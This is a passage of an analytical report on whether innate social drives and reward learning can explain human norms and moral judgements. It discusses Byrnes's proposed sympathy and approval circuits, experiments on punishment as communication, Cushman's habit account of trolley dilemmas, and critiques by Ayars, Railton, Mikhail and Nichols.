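David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) describes how one person's distress might trouble another. When a man sees a friend wince, he forms an idea of the friend's pain. The idea becomes livelier until he feels some pain himself, and this happens most easily with people who are near him, resemble him or are related to him. Hume called this process sympathy and thought it also explains why people care about their reputation, since a man who knows that others admire him shares their pleasure and feels it as pride.

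Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, also derives both kinds of concern from one mechanism, but he locates it in unlearned brain circuits. His preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) divides the brain into two systems. One, which includes the cortex and striatum, acquires nearly all its knowledge through learning after birth. The other, made up of the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genes specify, and these supply the rewards. But the genes cannot specify a social reaction to "Anna has insulted me," because the brain has to learn the concepts of Anna and of an insult. Byrnes suggests that crude innate detectors respond to signs of another person, and that learning in the amygdala then extends the reaction to situations the detectors cannot recognise, such as remembering a friend who is miles away.

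In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes proposes that one such circuit responds to what another person seems to feel. The reward depends on whether an innate setting marks that person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: their pleasure is rewarding and their suffering is punishing | Approval: their good feelings about me are rewarding and their bad feelings are punishing |
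| Enemy | Schadenfreude: their suffering is rewarding and their pleasure is punishing | Provocation: picking a fight with them is rewarding |

Suppose Nadia is watching a chess final between a friend and a rival. If the friend blunders, she winces, and if the rival blunders, she is delighted. If the friend then looks up and smiles at her, she feels a different kind of pleasure. If the rival glares at her, she may enjoy having annoyed him. Byrnes treats these four rewards as labels for groups of situations that trigger the same circuit. The strength of the reward also depends on how important the other person seems, so a smile from the world champion would please her more than one from the caretaker.

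In Byrnes's theory, thoughts can trigger these rewards. In his example, if only the sight of a large spider were punishing, people would soon learn to feel better by shutting their eyes, even though the spider was still there. It is safer for the circuit to respond to the belief that a spider is nearby. Similarly, a friend's suffering can hurt even when the friend is in another country, and a man who puzzled over his boss's remark may feel a rush of pleasure an hour later when he realises it was a compliment.

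This supplies the unlearned drive missing from the explanation of why Ruth still enjoys keeping her word. When Ruth carries out the bathwater, she may picture the old man, or someone else she respects, seeing her do it. On Byrnes's view, that thought sets off the circuit directly. The reward would then not depend on past praise and would not have to fade as the bell's value did, though it may be weak if she is certain nobody will ever find out.

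### Looking away

Sympathy reward gives people a reason to relieve suffering, but also a reason to ignore it. Suppose a man has a grieving friend, and thinking about her lowers his reward by 5 units an evening. If he visits her, she feels better and he regains the 5 units, but the effort uses up 2, so he gains 3. If he stays at home with a film that takes his mind off her, he gains 5, so with no other drive at work, he will watch the film.

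Byrnes lists several other ways to escape the discomfort. The man can persuade himself that his friend is coping well or that she does not matter much. He can come to see her as an enemy, perhaps by deciding that she brought the trouble on herself. People can also stop seeing someone as a person, which Byrnes thinks helps explain how they could be indifferent to the suffering of slaves. A planner who wants relief has a motive to find these views convincing.

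Byrnes asks why anyone ever attends to a suffering friend. He thinks approval is part of the answer, because it is pleasant to imagine oneself as a compassionate person whom others would admire. Anxiety may also hold people's attention on the trouble against their will, and love and a general interest in other people are probably separate drives. If he is right, sympathy reward alone does not produce what we ordinarily call concern for others. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues discuss research that distinguishes people who help to relieve their own distress from people who help even when they could easily avoid seeing the victim. The film-watcher belongs to the first group. The feedback account can explain the second group only if it adds more drives or some way for a person to adopt the friend's recovery as an aim.

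Wanting approval can also restrain sympathy. A woman who only wants her unhappy brother to feel better has a motive to slip an antidepressant into his coffee. If she also cares what he would think of her, she has a motive to ask him first. Asking is better, but she still has not recognised that the decision is his, and her respect for his wishes depends on how much his disapproval would hurt her.

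### Pride and the norms of one's friends

Approval reward explains a wider range of behavior than sympathy does. A girl can please the people she admires by telling the truth if they like honesty, or by wearing baggy jeans if they like those. In both cases she is following a norm, a standard that other people expect her to meet. Byrnes points out that people are selective about which norms they adopt. Thirteen-year-olds tend to copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds, which makes sense if approval counts for more when it comes from someone they look up to. A rebel may also be following the norms of a band or a film character.

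On this view, pride is approval that people give themselves by imagining how they look to others. The girl puts on the jeans alone in her room and briefly pictures her friends' reaction, which feels rewarding even though nobody has seen her. The reward is weaker than real praise but available at any moment. Byrnes guesses, without measurements, that people may picture others' reactions like this 10,000 times a day, often without noticing.

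He also thinks that the habit affects which desires people regard as their own. Suppose a man likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire walkers and mock bookish people, he is likely to regard walking as what he really wants and reading as a weakness. Among scholars, he might do the reverse. This would explain how approval could shape a person's conscience as well as his conduct, because it would affect which desires he wants to have.

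But the drive for approval rewards being admired, whatever people admire. It can make someone honest or ruthless, depending on what their friends are like. It can also make people hide mistakes, flatter their superiors and claim credit for other people's work. A defender of step (4) therefore can't use approval alone to explain why people sometimes condemn what everyone around them applauds.

### Circuits that nobody has found

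Much of this is conjecture, as Byrnes says. Neuroscientists have identified groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that drive hunger and others nearby that suppress it, and each group inhibits the other. Byrnes supposes that friend and enemy also correspond to two opposed groups of neurons, but nobody has identified either. He guesses that they are among the hundreds of small groups in the hypothalamus that researchers have not yet studied. He also accepts that evolution could equally well have produced two, three or seven circuits for the behavior he attributes to one.

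Researchers could at least test the idea of a single circuit. Byrnes thinks that bodily arousal on seeing another person amplifies all four rewards, and that some people we call sociopaths have unusually low arousal. If so, they should feel little sympathy and care little about approval, but enjoy food and warmth as much as anyone else does. The theory would have more trouble explaining people who crave approval but feel no sympathy. Byrnes could reply that these people learned to shut out others' pain because it upset them so much, but that reply would need separate evidence, because otherwise the theory could fit any combination of traits.

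Some parts of the account are therefore better supported than others. People obviously care about others' feelings and opinions, and the rats show that one animal's distress can change what another does. The friend-or-enemy setting and the single circuit are a proposed explanation for these effects. The feedback account needs only some unlearned social drives, so it would still hold if Byrnes were wrong about the number of circuits.

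### Who punishes first?

People also criticise and punish others who break norms. The desire for approval seems able to explain this, since a girl who admires honest people can win their approval by scolding a liar. One of Byrnes's readers objected that this desire could keep the practice going but could not start it. The scolding impresses honest people only if they take it as a sign that she values honesty, which they will do only if they already know that people punish what they dislike. In a community where nobody had ever punished anyone for breaking a norm, a scolding would earn no approval, so a person who wanted only approval would have no reason to scold. Sympathy for victims could start the punishment of harmful acts, but people also mock each other for harmless breaches of norms, such as wearing the wrong trousers.

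Byrnes replied with a two-stage account. In the first stage, people get angry for reasons unrelated to norms. Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth argues for sushi, which makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice's brain shifts Beth toward the enemy setting. Alice snaps at her, though nobody has broken a rule and Alice is not trying to impress anyone.

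In the second stage, people who have seen many such quarrels learn that someone who is angry at another person usually dislikes what that person is doing. Suppose Carol admires Doris, who loves baggy jeans. When Ella turns up in skinny jeans, Carol makes fun of her. Doris infers that Carol firmly favors baggy jeans, and Carol, who expects her to infer this, finds the thought rewarding. By this point, a harmless preference has become a norm that people enforce.

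The reply answers the objection if the first stage works, but Byrnes admits that he has not worked out how Beth turns from a friend into something closer to an enemy. Evidence from apes gives the first stage some support. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* (Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2022) reports that great apes seem to punish others out of spite but show little sign of punishing on behalf of a third party. Apes may therefore have quarrels like Alice's without displays like Carol's. This could be because they do not care about approval as people do, or because they cannot work out what an onlooker will infer. Gonzalez-Cabrera's explanation is that enforcing norms requires a human capacity to form intentions with others. If that is right, reinforcement and an approval drive would not be enough.

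### How approval passes on a norm

Once people respond to approval, it can carry norms from one generation to the next. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* defends this claim for norms in a minimal sense, as regular patterns of behavior. Its first argument is that learning from other people's reactions is safer than learning from natural consequences. A child who eats a poisonous mushroom may die, while a scolding for reaching toward one only hurts the child's feelings. Approval and disapproval also come sooner than natural results. A farmer who plants badly may wait a year for the crop to fail and then not know whether to blame the seed, the soil or the weather, whereas an experienced neighbor can frown at the mistake while he is still planting.

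Another argument is that natural selection would have favoured people who noticed approval and worked for it. People who moved from camp to camp with few belongings depended on others for food and protection, so a good reputation might have been the most valuable thing they had.

Both arguments depend on the person who approves being a reasonably honest teacher. A rival could mislead a learner by frowning at good planting and smiling at bad planting. The paper answers that early human groups already had enough interests in common for approval to be reasonably honest. It relies on the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who dates cooperative hunting to about 1.8 million years ago. When a whole party hunts together, everyone can see who takes too much meat, and everyone has weapons. Parents in such a group benefit from teaching their children to share, since greedy children may grow up to be left without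 hunting partners or threatened with spears. A rule of fair shares could arise in this way before anyone could put it into words. This shows only that social reinforcement could have begun to spread norms.

The same paper challenges the assumption that the drive for approval is innate. Pleased caregivers tend to bring food, warmth and gentle touch, while angry ones tend to bring loud voices. A baby could learn to value a pleased face as a goat learns to value a bell. The paper claims that approval could come to matter for its own sake through this learning alone. If so, the feedback account would need fewer basic drives, but it would again face the problem that learned values fade when the rewards stop. An adult may wince at the contempt of a stranger on a train even though he has nothing to lose by it. If approval is only a sign of other rewards, he should have stopped minding after years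 of harmless contempt from strangers.

A defender could reply that the lesson never becomes clear, because approval still predicts good things from most of the people he meets. Harlow's experiments with monkeys make me-first explanations based on food less attractive, but they concern attachment, and no one has run the equivalent experiment with approval. Doing so would be unethical, because it would require raising children whose caregivers' smiles predicted nothing.

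### Punishment as a message

So far, this report has treated praise and scolding as rewards and punishments, but they may work more like messages. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compares two teaching strategies. A teacher may try to shape behavior by rewarding the right acts, or she may use praise and blame to tell the learner what she wants.

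The strategies differ most clearly when a task has several steps. Suppose a woman teaches a dog to cross a lawn to the back door by giving it +1 for each step toward the door and −0.5 for each step away. A dog that seeks only reward can step forward and back repeatedly, gaining 0.5 each time, and would get the most reward by never reaching the door. To prevent this while still shaping the dog by reward, she would have to make the penalty for a step back as large as the reward for a step forward, as in Keramati and Gutkin's formula for thirst. But if the dog treats "good dog" as information about which way to go, her original feedback is clear, and the dog walks to the door.

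In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) had people train virtual animals to test whether they used feedback to comment on an action or to set up rewards for the animal to maximise. People gave feedback on isolated actions in one experiment and while the animal was learning in another. In both, their feedback made better sense as comment on the action. Adults seem to think about punishment in a similar way. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as one that hurts.

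These findings are mainly about what teachers do and what people expect, so a child could still learn by reinforcement from a parent who means to communicate. We can tell whether a child has learned from a punishment or a message by seeing what happens when it turns out to be a mistake. A boy sets down his cup just as his mother frowns, and she then explains that she was frowning at her phone. If the frown was simply a punishment worth −1, then with a learning rate of 0.5 the value of setting down the cup has fallen from 0 to −0.5. Her explanation doesn't change that value, which will move back toward zero only as he sets down the cup again without a frown. If he took the frown as a message, he can dismiss it as soon as she explains. Most children old enough to follow the explanation would probably do so, though some unease might remain.

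### Toys for toddlers who help

Reinforcement also doesn't easily explain a 2008 finding by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello that rewards could make twenty-month-olds less helpful. An adult dropped things and tried and failed to reach them, and the toddlers picked them up. Some toddlers got a toy each time, some got praise and some got nothing. The adult then continued to need help but stopped giving rewards. The children who had received toys now helped less often than those who had received praise or nothing.

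The learning rule predicts that helping will decline once the toys stop, but not by so much. If helping is worth 0.5 to a toddler in itself and the toy adds 1, the value of helping rises toward 1.5 during the rewarded phase. When the toys stop, each act of helping yields 0.5, so the value sinks back toward 0.5 without going below it. The rule therefore predicts that toddlers who had received toys will at every point be at least as willing to help as those who never got any.

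A defender could add that disappointment is itself punishing. A toddler who expects a toy and gets none would then feel worse than one who expected nothing, and the value of helping could drop below 0.5 for a while. If so, the difference should disappear once the children stop expecting toys, which a longer experiment could test. Alternatively, the toys may have changed what the children thought they were doing. A toddler might first pick up a clothes peg because a man needs it. If she gets a toy each time, she may start to see helping as a trade and stop when the toys stop. Praise need not have this effect, because a person can thank someone for a kindness without treating it as a trade.

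Either explanation goes beyond the simple rule, and the second makes the child's interpretation of the reward part of the cause. The reward is still feedback, but whether it is reinforcement depends on how the change comes about. A scolding can simply teach a boy that his mother disapproves of hitting. It can also reinforce his reluctance to hit if he finds her disapproval unpleasant, perhaps because he has an innate drive for approval.

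Both can happen in the same scolding, but what he becomes reluctant to do depends on what he thinks she minded. If he thinks it was the noise, he may hit more quietly. If he thinks it was his sister's pain, he may also stop pinching her, though nobody has scolded him for that. The reward can be identical in both cases, so the strength of the punishment cannot explain the difference. The feedback account also has to explain how children work out what a scolding is about.

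## Judging an act to be wrong

Once a boy works out that his mother scolded him because his sister was in pain, he knows what to avoid. According to step (4) of the feedback account, his later judgement that hitting is wrong is a value learned from the rewards and punishments that followed hitting. Critics agree that reward affects such judgements but doubt that it can produce them alone. Their proposed additions include innate moral rules, statistical inference and the ability to imagine how other people fare.

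### Two trolleys

The American psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed a detailed version of step (4) in 2013, based on the difference between habit and planning. As Ayars explains in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* (2016), rats that learned to press a lever for food while hungry will keep pressing it when full if a brain lesion prevents them from planning. Pressing still has a high value for them although they no longer want the food. Cushman thought people condemn some acts in a similar way. Pushing people has usually led to tears and trouble, so pushing has a low value in itself, even when it would do good.

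He applied the idea to two cases that philosophers have debated for decades. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people think the bystander should pull the lever but should not push the man, though each act kills one person and saves five.

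Suppose people evaluate an act by adding a value from planning and a value from habit. The value from planning is −1 for each death, and nothing else affects it. The value from habit is −6 for pushing a person and 0 for everything else here. These numbers are made up, and adding is only the simplest way to combine the two values.

| Choice | Planning | Habit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | −1 | 0 | −1 |
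| Leave the lever alone | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Push the man | −1 | −6 | −7 |
| Leave the man alone | −5 | 0 | −5 |

Planning favours acting in both cases. In the switch case habit does not oppose it, so the choice is easy. On the footbridge habit outweighs planning by 2. Someone with a weaker aversion to pushing, say −3, would push the man, but the margin would be only 1, so they would still find the decision hard. With eight workers on the track instead of five, even someone with the stronger aversion would push. The theory can therefore explain why the footbridge case feels like a dilemma and why people disagree about it.

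The value of −6 could come from the ordinary learning rule, if pushing other children repeatedly led to crying and an angry teacher. Few people have had similar experiences with pulling levers. The value belongs to an act in a situation, not to the arm movement alone, so a carpenter can learn to dislike swinging a hammer at someone and still enjoy swinging one at a nail.

Cushman used the same idea to explain why people think it worse to poison a man than to withhold the antidote. Habit learning mainly attaches values to available actions, not to doing nothing. People can therefore condemn the poisoning from habit, but have to think about the consequences to condemn withholding the antidote.

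Cushman also proposed an explanation for the doctrine of double effect, the principle that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good even though intending the same harm would be wrong. The bystander on the bridge has to aim for the trolley to hit the man, because the man's body stops it. The bystander at the lever has no such aim, since the worker's death does not help anyone. He suggested that choosing an aim is a mental act that can acquire a value of its own. Choosing to harm someone has usually ended badly, so people become averse to choosing it.

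### Rubber knives and a replica gun

Cushman, Gray and colleagues, in *Simulating Murder* (2012), tested whether people are averse to harmful acts even when they know nobody will get hurt. One group of volunteers performed five pretend attacks. They hit a research assistant's shin with a hammer (he wore a plastic pipe under a false trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica handgun in his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else perform the attacks. A third made similar movements without pretending to hurt anyone, such as slicing a cardboard loaf.

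The experimenters measured total peripheral resistance, which rises when blood vessels tighten under stress. They recruited 108 people but lost the bodily measurements of 33 because of equipment failures, their own mistakes and implausible readings.

| Average change from resting level | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend attacks | +75 | +47 |
| Watched pretend attacks | +34 | +10 |
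| Performed harmless acts | +29 | −28 |

Before the first attack, the performers' resistance had already risen by about 90, compared with about 30 in the other two groups. Watchers could imagine the same injuries as performers, and afterwards they reported feeling about as bad. If imagining the injuries caused the bodily reaction, the watchers should have reacted as strongly. Cushman and colleagues conclude that people are averse to the acts themselves.

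That reading is reasonable, but the performers had more to worry about than the watchers. Some may have been afraid of missing the pipe with the hammer. Others may have wondered what the experimenter would think of someone willing to shoot a man in the face, in which case their reaction came partly from a desire for approval. Presumably few of the volunteers had ever shot anyone, so their aversion to firing the gun would have to come from films, stories or warnings. Ayars points out that the evidence for habit learning from other people's experience is tentative. The brain signals associated with such learning are weaker when people only observe an outcome, and some studies have not found them in the expected region.

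The link from aversion to moral judgement is also uncertain. In another study in the same paper, volunteers counted backwards in sevens and then judged whether it would be acceptable to push someone off a sinking lifeboat to save the rest. Among the 51 with usable data, those whose blood vessels tightened more during the arithmetic found pushing less acceptable (r = −0.31, about a tenth of the variation). The relation disappeared when they had to answer yes or no. In the experiment with the pretend attacks, people who reacted more strongly were likewise less willing to sacrifice one person to save several (r = −0.32). But carrying out the attacks made no significant difference to these judgements compared with harmless actions such as slicing a cardboard loaf. The correlations may therefore show only that people who react strongly to stress of any kind also dislike sacrificing others.

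Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) tried to separate aversion to an act from concern for the victim. They asked people how upset they would be to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife, which hurts nobody, and to see a football player break a leg, which hurts someone but involves no act of their own. Only aversion to acts like the stage stabbing predicted that people would reject sacrificing one person to save more. Miller and Cushman (2013) argue in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You* that people's aversion to performing an act strongly influences their condemnation of others who perform it. They suggest that people imagine doing the act themselves and judge it by how bad that feels.

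This is better evidence that aversion to an act matters for judgement, but it does not show that people learned the aversion through reward and punishment. Cushman thought that some aversions to acts have an innate basis, and gave sibling incest as an example.

Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, found that people rely more on habit when learning to avoid harming others than when learning to avoid harming themselves. Their reliance on habit when others were at risk also varied with their moral judgements. Both results fit Cushman's theory. But *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* reports that people generally plan less when they choose for someone else, to a degree that depends on how much they care about others' welfare. Planning takes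 effort, and people may put less of it into choices for others, in which case harm would have no special tendency to create habits.

What Lockwood and colleagues studied also differs from what step (4) claims. A person who learns which of two options hurts a stranger has learned how to avoid hurting him, but she may have thought before the experiment that hurting strangers is wrong.

### Aversion without condemnation

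Ayars's first objection to Cushman is that experience makes people averse to many acts that they do not condemn. Suppose a nurse has given thousands of babies their injections and has come to dread it because they nearly always cry. If judging an act wrong were just having a low learned value for it, she would think that injecting babies is wrong, but she doesn't.

A defender might answer that the nurse does have a negative value for injecting babies, but that the vaccine's benefits outweigh it. But then she should feel about injections as many people feel about pushing the man, that there is something wrong with it even if it is justified. Most nurses see nothing wrong with vaccinating babies. Counting only the aversions that come from other people's distress doesn't help either, since the babies' crying is what makes her dread the job. Miller and Cushman's idea of imagining the act has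 the same problem, because the nurse can vividly imagine another nurse giving the injection, wince, and still approve.

Ayars's second objection is that there is hardly any evidence for a central prediction of the theory, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgements, other things being equal. If the theory is right, a judo teacher whose pupils have thanked her for thirty years of throwing them to the floor should be more willing to push the man off the bridge than a librarian who cares just as much about saving lives. People should also condemn typical ways of harming someone more than unusual ones. Pushing the man with one's hands should seem worse than knocking him off with one's hip, because children mostly get into trouble for using their hands.

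Two findings bear on the prediction, though neither tests it directly. The psychologist James Blair has argued that people high in psychopathy respond less than others do to signs of distress and have difficulty learning from bad outcomes. If ordinary people learn to avoid cruelty because their victims' distress punishes them, people with both deficits should learn it poorly, and they do tend to behave worse. But they differ from other people in many ways, so the association does not show which difference explains their behavior. *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture* describes a computer model that learns how much to rely on moral rules and how much on weighing good and bad consequences. A large online experiment on moral learning confirmed the model's predictions, which makes it more plausible that feedback changes how people make moral decisions. But a person can learn when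 it is useful to follow a rule against lying without having learned from reward that lying is wrong.

Ayars's third objection is that Cushman's explanation of why intentions matter depends on assumptions with little support. If a woman killed one man to save five by stirring poison into his tea, most people who reject pushing would probably reject this too. But stirring powder into a drink has usually had good results in the past. To explain why people condemn the poisoning, Cushman has to assume that the low value attaches to an act described abstractly, such as killing a person.

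Nobody can tell that stirring in a powder is a killing without predicting what the powder will do, yet habit learning was supposed to work without such predictions. Cushman accepted that habit learning cooperates with the kind of learning that predicts outcomes, and that habits can attach to categories that reasoning supplies. If they do, reward may explain why people recoil from acts they have classified as killings, but another process has to do the classifying. Much of moral disagreement is about how to classify an act, for instance whether turning off a ventilator is killing a patient or letting her die.

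### Pushing, beckoning and waving

The philosopher Peter Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, also thinks that people learn their moral intuitions, but he disagrees about what they learn. He begins with a puzzle for Cushman. A man who always flips the switch at the top of the cellar stairs will flip it even when going down to replace the dead bulb. But if he has no new bulb, a few weeks of darkness will break the habit. If the difference between pushing the man off the footbridge and pulling the lever were only a habit, it should have worn off too, yet philosophers have been thinking about the footbridge for decades, and pushing still seems worse to most of them.

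Cushman's defenders can reply that philosophers think about pushing people off bridges but never do it, so no real outcome changes the value they attach to pushing. But the defenders also have to say that habits can form through films and stories, because few people have shot or stabbed anyone. If imaginary stabbings can create an aversion to stabbing, then imagining hundreds of cases where a push saves lives should weaken the aversion to pushing.

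Railton then tried new cases on his introductory ethics students, who voted anonymously with handheld devices. In Loop, the side track leads back to the main one, so diverting the trolley saves the five only because the trolley hits a large man on the loop. In Beckon, a large man stands across the track and cannot see the trolley. If you beckon to him, he will step forward and his body will stop the trolley. In Wave, you can wave the five workers to safety, but a sixth person will see the wave, misunderstand it and step into the trolley's path. In Bus, a suicide bomber is running towards a crowded bus as you and a large man are getting off. You can save the passengers by pushing the man onto the bomber, but he and the bomber will both die.

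Railton also asked students whether they would trust a friend less after learning that the friend had done it.

| Case | Pushes someone? | Uses the victim to stop the threat? | Should do it | Would trust the friend less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | No | 85% | 18% |
| Wave | No | No | 87% | 13% |
| Loop | No | Yes | 90% | Not reported |
| Beckon | No | Yes | 42% | 79% |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | 41% | 78% |
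| Bus | Yes | Yes | 70% | 20% |

An aversion to pushing cannot explain these answers. Most students approved of pushing the man in Bus, and most disapproved of beckoning to the man in Beckon, although beckoning is a friendly gesture that nobody has learned to fear. An aversion to using a person as a means does not explain the answers either, because it applies equally to Loop and Beckon, yet more than twice as many students approved of Loop as of Beckon.

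These were informal polls of 30 to 45 students at a time, and the students saw how the class had voted before answering later questions. Railton does not present them as proper experiments, but the differences are large, and he reports that the pattern of answers has hardly varied from year to year.

Railton thinks the answers about trust point to the explanation. Although 41% of the class had said that pushing the man off the footbridge was right, nobody said they would trust a friend more for doing it. So the loss of trust was not simply disapproval of the act. Railton suggests that when students imagine a case, they quickly go through how it would feel to act, how it would look to others and how they would explain themselves afterwards. Someone who could throw a stranger off a bridge, or lure him to his death with a friendly gesture, seems unusually callous. Pushing the man in Bus seems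 more like defending a group under attack. Railton cites several studies in which people who were willing to push the man scored higher on measures of psychopathy, which gives some support to the suspicion of callousness.

If he is right, people's intuitions can respond to good reasons that they cannot put into words. This would matter for a well-known puzzle. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people said that this was wrong. Many mentioned birth defects or emotional damage when asked why, and when they had to admit that neither applied, they stuck to their verdict without a reason.

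This is what we should expect on Cushman's theory, according to which people condemn the act because of its own low value and then look for harmful results to justify the condemnation. Railton replies with a variation in which the brother and sister play Russian roulette instead. Again nobody gets hurt and they feel closer afterwards, but they were obviously reckless. Perhaps people who object to what Julie and Mark did also have its risks in mind, rather than inventing a reason afterwards. This reply is more convincing for people who mention the risk of emotional damage than for people who accept that the risk was tiny but condemn the siblings just as firmly.

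Railton's account keeps much of the feedback account, because his learners predict what will happen, find out they were wrong and correct their picture of the world. But many of their errors are about facts, such as what a person intended or whether someone got hurt, rather than about how much reward they received. A child can learn from such an error without anyone punishing her for it.

### Distinctions that nobody taught

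John Mikhail, an American legal scholar, argues, by analogy with Noam Chomsky's theory of language, that people have an innate moral grammar. Children hear a limited number of sentences, many of them incomplete, yet come to know rules of grammar that their parents could not state. Chomsky concluded that part of this knowledge must be innate, and Mikhail argues the same about morality. Young children treat deliberate harm differently from accidental harm, and people who have never heard of the doctrine of double effect make moral judgments that fit it. Yet hardly any parent explains to a child when it is permissible to cause a death as a side effect.

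On this view, reward might affect how strongly children feel about a rule or whether they obey it, but it would not supply the rule's content. That would refute step (4) for the distinctions Mikhail has in mind. But his argument assumes that children could not have worked out those distinctions from what they see and hear.

Shaun Nichols, an American philosopher, and his colleagues think children could infer how broad a rule is from the violations they hear about. Suppose a girl is trying to work out from adults' complaints whether a rule forbids only making a mess or also forbids leaving a mess that someone else made. Say there are ten ways to break the narrow rule, and the wide rule forbids these and ten more, all equally common. Under the narrow rule, each way of making a mess has a one in ten chance of being the next violation she hears about. Under the wide rule, the chance is one in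 twenty. Each complaint about making a mess therefore doubles the odds in favour of the narrow rule. If she began with no preference between the two, four such complaints make the odds 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%, although nobody has told her that leaving a mess is allowed.

In experiments by Nichols and his colleagues, adults learned invented rules from a few examples of violations. They tended to think a rule applied only to causing something when every example involved someone causing it, but they inferred a wider rule that also covered letting it happen when some of the examples involved that.

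Reinforcement could also produce the distinction between making a mess and leaving one, since a girl who gets into trouble only for making messes will learn a low value for making them and no value for leaving them. The two explanations differ when an adult complains about a mess that someone else left. A girl who infers rules can immediately reject the narrow rule against making messes, because it did not forbid leaving one. A girl who learns only by reinforcement lowers the value of leaving that mess slightly and may need several more scoldings. People can also learn a rule from examples in which they neither broke it nor suffered for it, as the adults in these experiments did. Reinforcement cannot easily explain this unless it includes learning from other people's experience.

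An observer can also infer how much someone cares about others. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, describe a person's moral outlook as a set of weights on the welfare of different people, such as relatives, friends and strangers. In a simple version, the value of an act is its benefit to the person who does it plus w times its benefit to a stranger. Suppose a boy sees his father give a stranger a coat that is worth 4 to the father and 10 to the stranger. If the father chose by this formula, his w is more than 0.4. Later the father declines to give up 9 to bring another stranger 10, so w is less than 0.9. These two acts are enough for the boy to predict that his father would give up 3 to bring a stranger 10, even if the boy has never seen him face a similar choice.

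This explains how the boy learns what his father values, but not why he would come to value it too. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose two motives. The first is a tendency to adopt the values of people we value. The second is a tendency to make our principles fit our feelings about particular people. If a woman who distrusts foreigners becomes fond of a foreign colleague, she can remove the inconsistency by caring more about foreigners in general. The second motive could explain why attitudes sometimes change too fast for the first to explain, since people who only adopted their elders' values would never come to care about anyone no elder had cared about.

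Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also allow for Mikhail's view that part of moral judgment is innate. They suggest that people may innately give some weight to others' welfare but learn from their culture how much to give to whom. Some societies regard hiring one's brother as corrupt, and others think it monstrous to hire a stranger instead, so at least the weights have to be learned.

Drives could still supply the motives. A boy may adopt his father's values because he loves his father and wants his approval, much as Byrnes describes. On this combined view, the boy cares about the rule because of reward, but he works out what the rule is by inference. Step (4) would then be partly right, but a learned value alone could not explain the content of the judgement.

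### When the teacher says it is allowed

Preschoolers generally accept that they may wear pyjamas to school if a teacher announces it, but they say that hitting each other is still wrong even if she announces that it is allowed. The psychologists Judith Smetana and Elliot Turiel made this contrast between moral and conventional rules central to the study of moral development. Railton reports that children in many cultures usually grasp it by the age of three or four, and that they regard moral violations as more serious. He thinks it unlikely that most parents have reinforced their children for telling the two kinds of rule apart.

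Parents may not reward the distinction itself, but they do react differently to the two kinds of violation. The mothers Dahl observed, for example, were firmest about harm to others. So a child could learn from reactions alone that hitting is worse than spilling milk. But that doesn't explain why children think a teacher's permission can make wearing pyjamas acceptable but not hitting.

Suppose a girl has learned a value of −2 for wearing pyjamas to school and −6 for hitting, both entirely from scoldings. If she plans, she can tell from the teacher's announcement that neither will bring a scolding today, so she should accept both. If she acts from habit, the announcement doesn't change either value, so she should reject both. Children's actual answers don't fit either prediction.

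The feedback account does better if it includes sympathy. It can then assume that −3 of the −6 for hitting comes from scoldings and −3 from the other child's tears. The teacher can stop the scoldings but cannot stop a punch from hurting, so a girl who plans will give pyjamas a value of 0 and hitting a value of −3. She can therefore distinguish harmful acts from breaches of convention without a special moral faculty or a reward for doing so. The account also predicts that children who have no sympathy for a victim will treat the harmful act as a matter of convention.

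Some of the evidence Railton cites is harder to fit into this account. Young children comfort the victim of a wrong even when the victim shows no distress, so they cannot merely be reacting to tears. From about the age of six, some children in meat-eating families refuse to eat meat, and they mention animals' suffering more often than children from vegetarian families do. These children give up food they have enjoyed all their lives, while people they love eat it at the same table, because of suffering that is out of sight.

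A defender can say that the thought of a suffering animal is itself punishing, as Byrnes's theory allows, and that may well be why such a child cares. But the child also had to discover that the chop on her plate came from an animal and connect this with what she already thought about hurting people or pets. Her siblings may love animals just as much and never make the connection, or make it and keep eating meat.

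### Six marks of a moral judgement

Railton lists six features that moral judgements have under all the main moral theories, so that he can study how people learn morality without first deciding which theory is true. Moral judgements are impartial, general and consistent, appeal to no special authority, guide thought and action, and are concerned with harm and benefit to the people affected. Someone who believes that acts are wrong only because God forbids them might reject the point about authority, but most of the list is hard to dispute. The list can be used to test how close a learned value can come to a moral judgement.

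Learned values guide action, since that is their function. Railton adds that moral concern must not be merely instrumental. Habit meets this condition in one sense, because a person acting from habit expects nothing in return. Learned values can also be general. A child who groups pinching with hitting because both make people cry has a value that covers cases she has never encountered.

Consistency is harder to explain. Habit learning stores a separate value for each kind of act, and the learning rule doesn't compare them. Cushman and colleagues point out that someone can sign an order for torture or press a button that drops a bomb without feeling the revulsion produced by a pretend attack with a rubber knife. A person who plans can notice that the results are as bad as those of acts that revolt her, or worse, and may be disturbed by her own calm. She would be disturbed only if she cared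 about treating like cases alike, and the learning rule doesn't explain why she would care.

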